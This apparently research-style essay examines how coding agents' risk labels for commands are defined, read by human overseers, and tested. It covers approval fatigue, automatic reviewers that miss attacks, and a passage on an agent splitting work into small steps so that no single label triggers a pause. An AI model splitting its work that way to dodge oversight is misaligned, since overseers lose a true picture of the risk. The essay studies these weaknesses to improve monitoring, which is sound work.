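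3. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so at least one of the fixed rules does as well as the mixture.
4. If the overseer then adjusts to that rule, the payoff can only stay the same or rise.

The best sharp code is therefore at least as good as any vague one, however few labels there are. Lipman illustrates this with a driver who must pick out a stranger from three people at an airport and can see only how their heights compare. A blind guess succeeds a third of the time. If a colleague can send one of two words, the best code uses one for people above the median height and the other for people below it. The driver tries the tallest person after the first word and the shortest after the second, and succeeds 58% of the time. Another stable code uses one word for middling heights and the other for everyone else. After the second word, the driver has to choose at random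 between the tallest and the shortest, so this code succeeds only about 43% of the time.

Lipman also answers several defences of vague words. If the agent can't measure the risk exactly, it can apply a sharp rule to its own estimate, such as using HIGH whenever the estimate exceeds 20%. If "risky" should mean something different on a test server and a live one, each can have its own sharp boundary. Another defence is that people learn words from clear examples and never observe the exact boundary. Lipman replies that for height they could consult a dictionary and a tape measure, but he concedes that the defence has some appeal for words like "nice", which are hard to quantify. Risk is more like niceness than height, since no instrument measures the danger of a command before it runs.

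The argument doesn't establish how much a vague code loses. *Towards an ecology of vagueness* (Correia and Franke, 2017) gives an example in which a speaker has two words for heights between 40 and 280 cm, all equally likely. The best code switches words at 160 cm. The listener guesses 100 cm for one word and 220 cm for the other, and is off by 30 cm on average. If the speaker instead chose between the words by coin toss for heights between 130 and 190 cm, a quarter of all cases, the best guesses would stay the same and the average error would rise only to about 34 cm.

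For risk labels, the loss from a vague boundary depends on how far from the boundary the labels are inconsistent. Suppose an overseer considers running a harmful command 19 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If a command has probability p of doing harm, and a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 19p from running the command and 1 − p from stopping it. These are equal at 5%, so the boundary should be there. At 6%, the expected loss from running the command is only 0.2 higher than from stopping it, but at 50% it is 9 higher. An agent therefore does very little damage if it labels risks of 4% to 6% inconsistently, but a great deal if it sometimes labels a 50% risk LOW.

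Borderline cases also make it hard to notice changes in how a model uses a label. Suppose a model marks 50 of 100 borderline commands HIGH in one month and 30 in the next. An engineer could defend every label and would notice the change only by comparing the counts.

### Why learned categories come out blurred

Lipman thinks standard models of communication leave something out, and later work has tried to supply it. He doesn't conclude that people should stop speaking vaguely.

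One change to Lewis's game is to give partial credit for near misses. In the original game, an act is either right or wrong, but a guess of 100 cm for someone 110 cm tall is nearly as good as a perfect one. With partial credit, the receiver does best by assuming a case near the middle of each word's range, and the sender does best by choosing the word whose typical case is closest to the actual one. Each word therefore comes to cover a continuous stretch of the scale, centred on a typical case. Similarly, an engineer who sees HIGH might picture a typical dangerous command, and a model would communicate best by using HIGH for commands closer to that one than to a typical MEDIUM command.

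Partial credit also makes a code much easier to learn. O'Connor (2013), in *The Evolution of Vagueness*, cites simulations of Lewis's original game in which simple learners failed to develop a successful code almost 60% of the time with eight states. In her own simulations with partial credit, learners could succeed with hundreds of states. But the best codes in these games still have sharp boundaries, so partial credit explains how categories arise but not why their boundaries are vague.

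Franke, Jäger and van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, Signaling & Bounded Rationality*, tried two explanations for vagueness. In the first, players remember only the most recent rounds and choose the best response to what they remember. With 500 states, three signals and a memory of 200 rounds, the players divided the scale into three roughly equal parts whose boundaries moved back and forth. Each player's boundaries are sharp at any one moment but look blurred when averaged over thousands of rounds.

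In the second explanation, players make noisy choices. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of option i and λ measures how reliably the player picks the better option. In Lewis's two-state game, the signals carry no information in equilibrium if λ is 2 or less. At λ = 3, the formula gives an equilibrium in which the sender uses the right signal about 93% of the time. With 100 states and three signals, a λ of 20 produced three clear categories that blended into one another, and here each player's own use was blurred at every moment.

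O'Connor attributes vague boundaries to the way learners generalise. In her simulations, a sender who succeeds with a signal becomes more likely to use it again for the same state and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. In her example with ten states and two signals, one near-perfect success in state 5 raises the chance of repeating the signal from 50% to 85% in that state, to 79% in states 4 and 6, and to 62% in states 3 and 7. Near a boundary, each success with one signal also makes that signal more likely in cases that belong to the other, so the boundary can never become completely sharp.

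Generalising makes learning faster, which can matter more than precision. In a game with 1,000 states and four signals, learners who generalised widely reached 89% of the best possible payoff after a million rounds, while learners who didn't generalise reached 41%. Precision matters more given enough time. With 200 states and 40 signals, the widest generalisation did best after 100,000 rounds, but a much narrower one did best after ten million.

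Franke and Correia (2016), in *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games*, found a similar benefit when players imitate successful behaviour but sometimes confuse similar cases. The resulting codes are vague but mostly efficient, and the confusion helps the players avoid poor categories. Correia and Franke are dissatisfied with all these models, including their own, because a sharp code would do better and players fail to reach it only because the models rule it out. O'Connor also accepts that a cleverer learner might be both fast and precise.

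Limited memory is probably the least relevant of these explanations for a trained language model, because the model's parameters don't change as it works. But an agent's record of recent commands can influence its next label, so the boundary it uses might move during a long task or differ between two tasks.

Noisy choice describes language models almost literally. A model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula of the same form, in which a setting called the *temperature* corresponds to 1/λ. The scores come from training and are not payoffs, but the effect near a boundary is similar. If LOW and MEDIUM have almost equal scores, the model will output each of them some of the time. A developer can make the label look stable by turning the randomness off, but a small change in the prompt can still change the label, as it did when He and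 colleagues reversed the order of the definitions.

Generalisation is likely to matter most. Rewarding one label adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other cases, which affects how it labels similar commands. O'Connor's states lie along a line, where neighbours are always about equally dangerous, but two commands that look alike can have very different effects. `rm -rf build/*` empties one folder, while an extra space turns it into `rm -rf build /*`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. A model that generalises from how commands look would blur a boundary that engineers consider clear.

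### When a vague word says more than a precise one

Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, defend vague words in a different way. In their example, a speaker thinks that 40 people probably attended an event (64%), that 30 or 50 is possible (16% each), and that 10, 20, 60 or 70 is very unlikely (1% each). "Between 10 and 70" is the narrowest range that is sure to be true, but it makes a listener treat all seven numbers as equally likely. If the speaker says "around 40" instead, the listener doesn't know how wide a range the speaker has in mind, but every possible range includes 40 and fewer reach as far as 70. The listener therefore gives the most weight to 40 and less to numbers further away, as the speaker does. The listener's beliefs end up closer to the speaker's after "around 40" than after "between 10 and 70" (0.65 against 0.89 by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure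 that Sullivan and Koller used for language drift).

This doesn't contradict Lipman, because the speaker could follow a fixed rule that assigns "around 40" to certain beliefs, and he would call that use of the phrase precise. Égré and Spector call the phrase vague because its meaning leaves the width of the range open, whatever rule the speaker follows. They also leave messages that state the probabilities directly out of their comparison, because they regard these as cumbersome. Lipman considers that assumption critical, and it is much less convincing for a language model, which can write "4%" as easily as "low". An agent could convey how sure it is about a risk by giving a number alongside the label.

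### Ten safe steps and one unsafe job

A sharp boundary can still mislead if nobody has decided what the label applies to. Suppose LOW means a chance of harm below 5%, and a job consists of ten commands, each with an independent 1% chance of doing harm. All ten are correctly marked LOW. The chance that at least one of them does harm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

so the job as a whole is not LOW by the same definition. The sixth command already takes the total past 5%. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful command in longer and shorter jobs.

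| Commands in the job | 0.01% risk each | 1% risk each | 4.9% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 5.9% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Every command in the table is labeled LOW. An agent that runs 300 commands in an afternoon would need an average risk below about 0.017% per command to keep the total risk under 5%.

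The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dorothy Edgington on a similar problem, the "dieter's paradox", in which one chocolate never makes a difference that the dieter cares about. But every number in the splitting problem is exact, so it doesn't depend on vagueness. It arises because small risks add up to a total that their separate labels don't show.

The result depends on the commands being independent. If all ten rely on the same assumption, such as that a backup exists, they may all be harmless or all harmful, and the risk of the whole job could be as low as 1%. Dependence can also raise the risk, when steps are harmless alone but harmful in combination. Reading a file of passwords may be routine, and so may sending data to an outside website, but doing one after the other can leak the passwords. The label on the second command therefore has to take the first into account.

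The same work can also get different labels depending on how the agent packages it. If it joins the ten commands into a single script, that script has a 9.6% risk and can't be labelled LOW. If it runs them separately, no command's label reaches the threshold. An agent that loses reward whenever it has to pause would have a reason to split its work into small pieces, even if it labelled each piece honestly.

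The right unit depends on the decision the label informs. A harness that decides whether to run a single command needs a label for that command. A user who approves a plan and then steps away needs one for the whole job. The harness could serve both by keeping a running total of the estimated risks and pausing when it reaches a limit. Adding the percentages never understates the chance that something goes wrong, even if the commands aren't independent. In the example, the sum is 10% instead of 9.6%.

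A running total needs numbers, however. If the harness has only the label LOW for each of ten commands, their combined risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50%. So it matters whether an agent can translate reliably between its labels and probabilities.

### What "possible" and "unlikely" mean in numbers

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65%, and was surprised to learn that a State Department official had taken it to mean a much lower one. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what chance they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the sentence.

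Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 language models a similar test. They asked each model to give each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", a number from 0 to 100, and repeated each question ten times. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

The models' average answers put the expressions in the same order as people's and matched them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average obscures a split between some people who take "possible" to mean close to 0 and others who take it to mean close to 50. No scale should use such a word as a label, even if everyone agrees on its rank.

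The models also gave higher numbers than people did to most of the other words, including "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model describes data loss as unlikely, an engineer may therefore infer a lower risk than the number the model gives that word. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. The gap between models and people looked about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference was barely significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

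Asking for explanations usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it made the models disagree more with one another and confused some of them. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or 90%. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt.

These numbers show how a model reads a word on its own, but it may use the word differently in a sentence. Petridis and colleagues cite a study by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it came with a statement they considered true. People do this too, but much less.

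Petridis and colleagues devised a *round trip* to check whether a model interprets a word the same way it uses it. They gave the model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the difference between the two numbers. Each model did 150 round trips.

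Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few phrases can't recover every number. If its answers take k different values, evenly spread, the average error can't fall below 25/k. A model that ignored its input and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. The table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Different values (k) | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
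|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50, though that doesn't mean their answers were random. Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times to see how often a random pairing did as well. Only Mistral-7B was indistinguishable from chance by every standard they applied. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company.

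The first half of the round trip also measures vagueness in Lipman's sense, since it shows whether a model uses different words for the same case. GPT-5.4 almost always chose the same phrase for a given number, while Gemma4 8B chose about three different phrases in five attempts.

Testers could run the same check on a risk scale by asking an agent for a probability of harm, then a label, and then, in a new conversation, what probability that label suggests. With three labels, the average error over the whole range would be at least 8.3 points. A small error would show only that the model uses its labels consistently. If it used "unlikely" for 80% and also read "unlikely" as 80%, it would pass the check while misleading anyone who takes the word in its usual sense, like two players who had settled on the reversed code in Lewis's game.

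### Defining the levels by numbers

Kent's solution was to attach numbers to the words. In his scheme, "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12. If risk labels had numerical bands like these, engineers wouldn't have to guess what LOW means, and testers could measure the labels' calibration.

But a band is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, and an agent may have no sound basis for saying that a command has a 4% chance of doing harm. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues in which models almost always stated near-maximum confidence, whether or not their answers were right. Labeling such an estimate LOW would make it look more reliable than it is. Sharp limits also make it obvious how low an agent's estimate must be to avoid a pause, since a command rated 4.9% goes through and one rated 5.1% doesn't.

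The boundary should also depend on the stakes. The 5% limit suits an overseer who considers harm 19 times as bad as a needless stop. If harm would be 99 times as bad, the limit should be 1%. Therefore, unless the developer defines the bands separately for each project, they will be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

Defining what counts as harm is harder. Lipman points out that contracts often require "appropriate care" because the parties can't foresee every situation. A definition of HIGH as "more than a 20% chance of permanent data loss" is sharp, but it doesn't cover an agent that emails a customer's records to the wrong person. "Significant security impact" covers that case, and others that no developer has thought of, because it is vague. So it makes sense to use numbers for how likely the harm must be, and more open language with examples for the kinds of harm that count.

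Adding a separate label for borderline cases would not remove the vagueness. As Franke and colleagues note, a category between the clear cases and the rest needs its own boundaries, and these are no more natural than the one it replaces. Instead, a developer can tell the agent to choose the higher level whenever two seem equally suitable. This does little harm if the doubtful cases lie close to the right boundary. But if the agent is unsure about a large share of its commands, it will mark many harmless ones HIGH, and overseers will have less reason to stop for that label.

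## How overseers' own reading of a label changes

A model can keep using the label HIGH in the same way while its overseers start to read it differently. An engineer's idea of a dangerous command depends partly on the commands they have seen recently. If an agent improves and dangerous commands become rare, an ordinary command may start to look alarming.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this effect in seven experiments. In the simplest, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students that share stayed the same throughout, and for the others it fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling some dots blue that they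 had earlier called not blue, while the other students judged as they had at the start.

The other experiments varied the procedure and the subject matter.

| What changed | Participants | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots became rare | 21 | Widened |
| The same, with a warning that they would | 39 | Widened |
| The same, with instructions or payment to stay consistent | 91 | Widened |
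| The same, but all at once | 37 | Widened |
| Blue dots became common | 22 | Narrowed |
| Threatening faces became rare | 48 | Widened |
| Unethical research proposals became rare | 84 | Widened |

The payment was a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. On the researchers' statistical measure, it made the shift about 30% smaller than in people who had no instructions. People who were told to be consistent but weren't offered the bonus shifted somewhat more than those who had no instructions.

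The experiment with research proposals most resembles reviewing commands, because participants read short texts and approved or rejected them. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, participants became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

Suppose an engineer audits 1,000 commands a month. In January, 50 are clearly dangerous and 100 are borderline. The engineer thinks all of the dangerous ones and 20 of the borderline ones should be labeled HIGH, for a total of 70. By June the agent has improved, and only 10 commands are clearly dangerous, while 100 are still borderline. If the engineer now thinks 60 of the borderline ones should be HIGH, the total is still 70. The audit shows no progress, even though the number of clearly dangerous commands has fallen by 80%.

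The engineer may also lose trust in labels that haven't changed. If the agent still marks the same kinds of borderline command MEDIUM, it now seems to the engineer to understate the risk of 40 commands that would have passed in January. If the developers train the next version on the engineer's corrections, the model will learn the wider standard. People can keep a label's meaning fixed during training only if their own standard doesn't change, and the standards of Levari's participants shifted within a single session.

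### How well the finding has held up

Other researchers have reproduced the result with colours, including in two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. A related study of 419 young women found that those who were shown thin bodies increasingly often became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, tried this in 2024 with 201 women and found only a small shift in the same direction, which could have been chance. It attributed this to the design both studies used, in which few of the pictures came from the range where women's judgements were most likely to shift. The failure to replicate is therefore weak evidence about whether the effect is real.

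Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal. They cite evidence that it occurs when people judge women's bodies but not men's, which is hard to explain if people respond only to how often they see something. The leading explanation, *range-frequency theory*, holds that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen. A dot in the middle of Levari's range is bluer than half the dots at the start, but bluer than 94% of them once only 6% come from the blue end. In later work by Levari, adding more extreme examples of the rare category weakened or removed the effect. An engineer who occasionally saw disastrous commands might therefore be less inclined to find routine ones alarming.

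A program that reads labels may shift the other way. Albrecht and Spektor trained a neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare. The network identified nearly every case in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. A monitor trained to minimize errors could likewise start calling doubtful commands safe as dangerous ones became rare. But their network was tiny, so a language model acting as a reviewer might behave quite differently.

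### Why feedback reverses the effect

People also narrow a rare category if someone tells them whether they were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed coloured dots to 51 people, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. People called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as in Levari's experiments, but called fewer dots blue when they got it.

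Lyu and colleagues think people respond to whatever information they have about their own performance. Without feedback, they notice that they keep answering "not blue" and suspect that they have become too strict. With feedback, they learn about their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms because nearly every dot is now purple, so they become more cautious about answering "blue".

In more realistic tasks, narrowing has been easier to find than widening. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked 803 people, many of them medical students, to identify skin cancers in photographs. When cancers were rarer and people got feedback, they needed stronger evidence to diagnose one. Without feedback, they became very slightly more willing to diagnose cancer, but the difference could have been due to chance. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and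 feedback in the identification of blast cells*, had novices and medical professionals look for abnormal blood cells, and found the same narrowing with feedback and little or no change without it.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from these and other studies that a category widens most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common it is, and have no clear standard for it. An engineer who reviews an agent's log for commands with "significant security impact" may well meet all three conditions. The same engineer gets some feedback when answering permission prompts, because they see the task continue after they approve a harmless command and lose time after they refuse one. But approving a dangerous command may have no visible result for weeks. Wolfe describes a similar imbalance at airports, where screeners may learn what was in a bag they stopped but probably never hear about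 a weapon they missed.

### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

People often miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. In some of the work they cite, people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30% to 40% when they were rare.

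When targets became rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one. This threshold, called the *criterion*, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, and by more when people got feedback after each answer. The true figure is probably lower, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. Even so, the direction was very consistent. People did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other things, so a tired reviewer who approves a dangerous command may still know what a dangerous command looks like.

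Participants in these studies had to find the target themselves, whereas a HIGH label points the engineer to a particular command. But most HIGH labels can be false alarms even if the agent labels quite well. Suppose it marks 90% of dangerous commands HIGH, along with 5% of safe ones. The table shows how 10,000 commands would be labelled if dangerous ones became ten times rarer and the agent's labelling didn't change.

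| Dangerous commands | Correct HIGH labels | False HIGH labels | Chance that HIGH means danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

An engineer who stops taking HIGH seriously in the second case may be right to do so. If stopping is worthwhile only above a 5% chance of harm, HIGH justified a stop before the agent improved but no longer does, even though the agent uses the label the same way. If the stakes call for a 1% limit, the engineer should still stop every time. People used to false alarms may not distinguish between these two situations.

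Practice can move the criterion back. In Wolfe's study, after people judged a set of photographs in which half the lesions were cancers, and got feedback, they were more willing to diagnose cancer in the next set. The length of the wait between sets made no noticeable difference. A short drill with many dangerous commands might make engineers more willing to refuse such commands, though they would also refuse more harmless ones.

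### What a 97% approval rate can show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. The company's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people click without reading, a habit that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone can't establish this, and neither could the 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default settings require approval for every file the agent writes and every shell command it runs, and most of these are harmless. Three very different hypothetical reviewers, each answering 1,000 prompts, would all approve 97%.

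| Reviewer | Prompts that deserve refusal | Correctly refused | Needlessly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Misses most dangers and refuses some prompts on a whim | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Catches everything but is fussy about harmless commands | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. But this comparison has a similar weakness, because people may reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach, which is a much less common reason to refuse permission to list a folder.

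The 97% also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users may have stopped reading prompts altogether, but their unprompted commands don't raise the approval rate.

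Anthropic got much better evidence of inattention from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While each worked on a coding task in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had answered at least 50 prompts.

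Each tester saw only one planted command, so those last two figures compare different people. Someone who clicks quickly will also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and they still missed a command that was clearly not borderline. The experiment did not test whether the word HIGH beside the command would have made them stop.

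Anthropic was promoting its automatic reviewer as a replacement for the prompts. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. But its decisions can change when Anthropic updates it. After Apollo Research found attacks that the reviewer missed, Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it was protecting. In a new set of attacks, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A command that the old version would have blocked might therefore get through after an update, regardless of how the agent judges it.

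### When people revise their standards as they grade

Some changes in an overseer's standard are improvements. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool for people who use language models to grade the output of other language models. EvalGen helps users write criteria and proposes several checks for each one, either short programs or prompts for a grading model. Users then grade a sample of outputs themselves, and the tool selects the checks that agree best with their grades.

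The researchers noticed that users kept changing their criteria as they graded, and named this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade with, but they work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs users had seen, so nobody could have written down all the criteria in advance.

Suppose an engineer checking an agent's labels finds a LOW on a command that uploads code to a public website. The engineer had been thinking only about deletions and now realises that publishing private code should be HIGH too. This change counts as learning because the engineer can state the new rule, give a reason for it, and would apply it to last month's commands as well. But if the same engineer accepted MEDIUM for deleting some old logs in a busy week, then called a similar deletion HIGH after a quiet week and could not point to any difference, that would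 be inconsistent.

Whether a standard should shift with its surroundings also depends on its purpose. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper, who should start counting speckled bananas as ripe when there are no yellow ones left, and a police officer, who should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. An engineer with time to check only ten commands a day can reasonably look for the ten riskiest, even on a safe day. But a rule about which commands need permission should change only if the likelihood or severity of harm changes.

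The two can be hard to tell apart, because people are good at finding reasons for a judgement they have already made. Regrading some old cases, mixed in with new ones, would help. If the engineer now also marks last month's log deletions HIGH, the standard has at least changed for both old and new cases.

Even an improved definition can create a mismatch. If the engineer remembers the new rule about publishing code but doesn't add it to the agent's prompt, the agent will keep marking uploads LOW under the old definition, and the engineer will think it is making mistakes when it is following its instructions. Comparisons over time will also be unreliable unless somebody regrades the earlier commands by the new rule.

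### What readers infer from the wording

An overseer rarely sees a label alone. In OpenHands, for example, the approval prompt can include the model's summary of the action, and a reader may judge the label partly by how convincing the summary sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from such text whether a model is right.

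The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Each model answered general-knowledge or exam questions, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Across the main experiments, 301 people read questions and the models' explanations, without seeing the calculated confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

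The researchers took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and calculated how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Using the model's own confidence | Using readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations hardly conveyed. On the exam questions, readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

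Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a new version of an agent wrote longer summaries, engineers might therefore trust its LOW labels more, even if it assigned them the same way as before.

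Matching the wording to the model's confidence made readers' estimates more accurate. The researchers found this afterwards by selecting cases in which a reader had happened to see suitable wording, so nobody used a system that matched the two. The matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the exam questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An engineer who learns that a LOW label is doubtful still has to be able to judge the command.

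## How to test what a label means

Each test of a label detects only some of the ways the label can fail. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, and 2% of them are dangerous. The agents mark 80% of the dangerous actions HIGH, along with 5% of the safe ones. After the developers update the model, the agents mark 50% of the dangerous actions HIGH, along with about 5.6% of the safe ones.

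| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions marked HIGH | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Safe actions marked HIGH | 490 of 9,800 | 550 of 9,800 |
| All actions marked HIGH | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| HIGH labels that are true | 25% | 15% |
| Dangerous actions among the rest | 0.43% | 1.07% |

A dashboard that counts HIGH labels would show 650 in both months, but the label is now less informative. By Skyrms's measure, the informational content of HIGH about danger fell from log₂ (0.246 / 0.02), or about 3.6 bits, to log₂ (0.154 / 0.02), or about 2.9 bits. When the label was HIGH, danger used to be about 12 times as likely as usual, and it is now about 8 times as likely. The absence of HIGH has lost more information. Without the label, the chance of danger used to be about a fifth of the usual rate, and it is now about half. The engineer can't see these changes at first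 because, of the figures in the table, the logs contain only the flag rate.

### Whether anything depends on the label

A label can't mean anything unless it varies with the situation. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call this variation *positive signalling*, and they call it *positive listening* when a signal changes what its receiver does.

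To test for signalling, the engineer collects actions known to be dangerous and actions known to be safe, then compares how often the agent marks each kind HIGH. The label fails if the two rates are the same. In the example, the label passes easily both before the update (80% of dangerous actions against 5% of safe ones) and after it (50% against 5.6%), so this test would miss the change. A label that responded to alarming words would also pass if dangerous commands contained more of them than safe ones.

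A signal can even vary with the situation by accident. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to play simple games in which each could send a message before acting. One network's messages predicted its own next move. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before the other network received it, so the sender could no longer gain anything by sending a good message. The messages still predicted the sender's moves about as well (0.198 on the researchers' measure, against 0.202 before). The two were correlated because the same layers of the network produced both. When separate networks produced them, the correlation almost disappeared (0.028). A coding agent in OpenHands also produces its command and its risk label together, so a correlation between them could be a similar by-product.

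A developer can test whether a label affects what its recipient does by changing the label and keeping everything else the same. In the games, changing the message had practically no effect on the other player's move 89% of the time with the smallest set of moves and 99.9% of the time with the largest. For a harness, the test means submitting the same command three times, marked LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. Under its default settings, OpenHands treats LOW and MEDIUM the same.

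To test human overseers, the engineer can show them all the same dangerous command, marked HIGH or LOW at random. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, 13.6% of testers refused. To reliably detect whether the word HIGH would raise that to 25%, the engineer would need about 185 people in each group. When the reader is a neural network, deleting the label is a worse test than swapping it. Lowe and colleagues warn that networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, even when the missing part carried no information.

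*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", since almost any response counts. An engineer who approved HIGH commands faster to get rid of them would also be responding to the label. Averages can also hide a response. If HIGH made half the engineers more careful and half less careful, the overall approval rate might not change.

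### Agreement beyond chance

The next step is to compare the agent's labels with the correct ones. Before the update, the agent in the example labels 160 dangerous actions and 9,310 safe ones correctly, or 94.7% of the total. An agent that never used HIGH would be right 98% of the time, so it would score higher on raw agreement even though its labels would be useless.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using its labels equally often but assigned them at random:

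κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agent marks 6.5% of actions HIGH, and 2% of actions are dangerous, so chance agreement is 0.065 × 0.02 + 0.935 × 0.98, or 91.8%. Kappa is therefore 0.36 before the update and 0.21 after it, although raw agreement falls by only 1.2 percentage points. The agent that never uses HIGH has a kappa of zero.

The correction for chance agreement also matters when people check a model that grades other models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a language model judged whether other models had refused a request. A human audit of 600 cases agreed with it 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.787. Those two numbers imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 65% of cases.

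Kappa depends on how common the dangerous cases are. If half of all actions were dangerous, an agent with the same 80% and 5% rates would have a kappa of 0.75 instead of 0.36. An engineer who saw kappa fall might blame the model when the only change was that dangerous actions had become rarer. It's safer to report the two rates separately and use kappa only to compare labels on the same cases.

### Relabelling without seeing the label

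All of this requires correct labels for comparison, which people usually have to supply. In *blind relabelling*, reviewers get the stated definition and the full record of an action, but not the agent's label, and choose a label themselves. If they saw LOW first, they might look for reasons to agree with it. The sample has to include actions that the agent did not mark HIGH, or reviewers won't find the dangers it missed.

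At least two reviewers should label each case independently. If they agree with each other but not with the agent, the agent has probably departed from the definition or missed a fact. If they disagree with each other, the definition is probably too vague to show who is wrong. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to check an automatic auditor of business agents. The auditor agreed with the human majority (kappa 0.88) about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.90).

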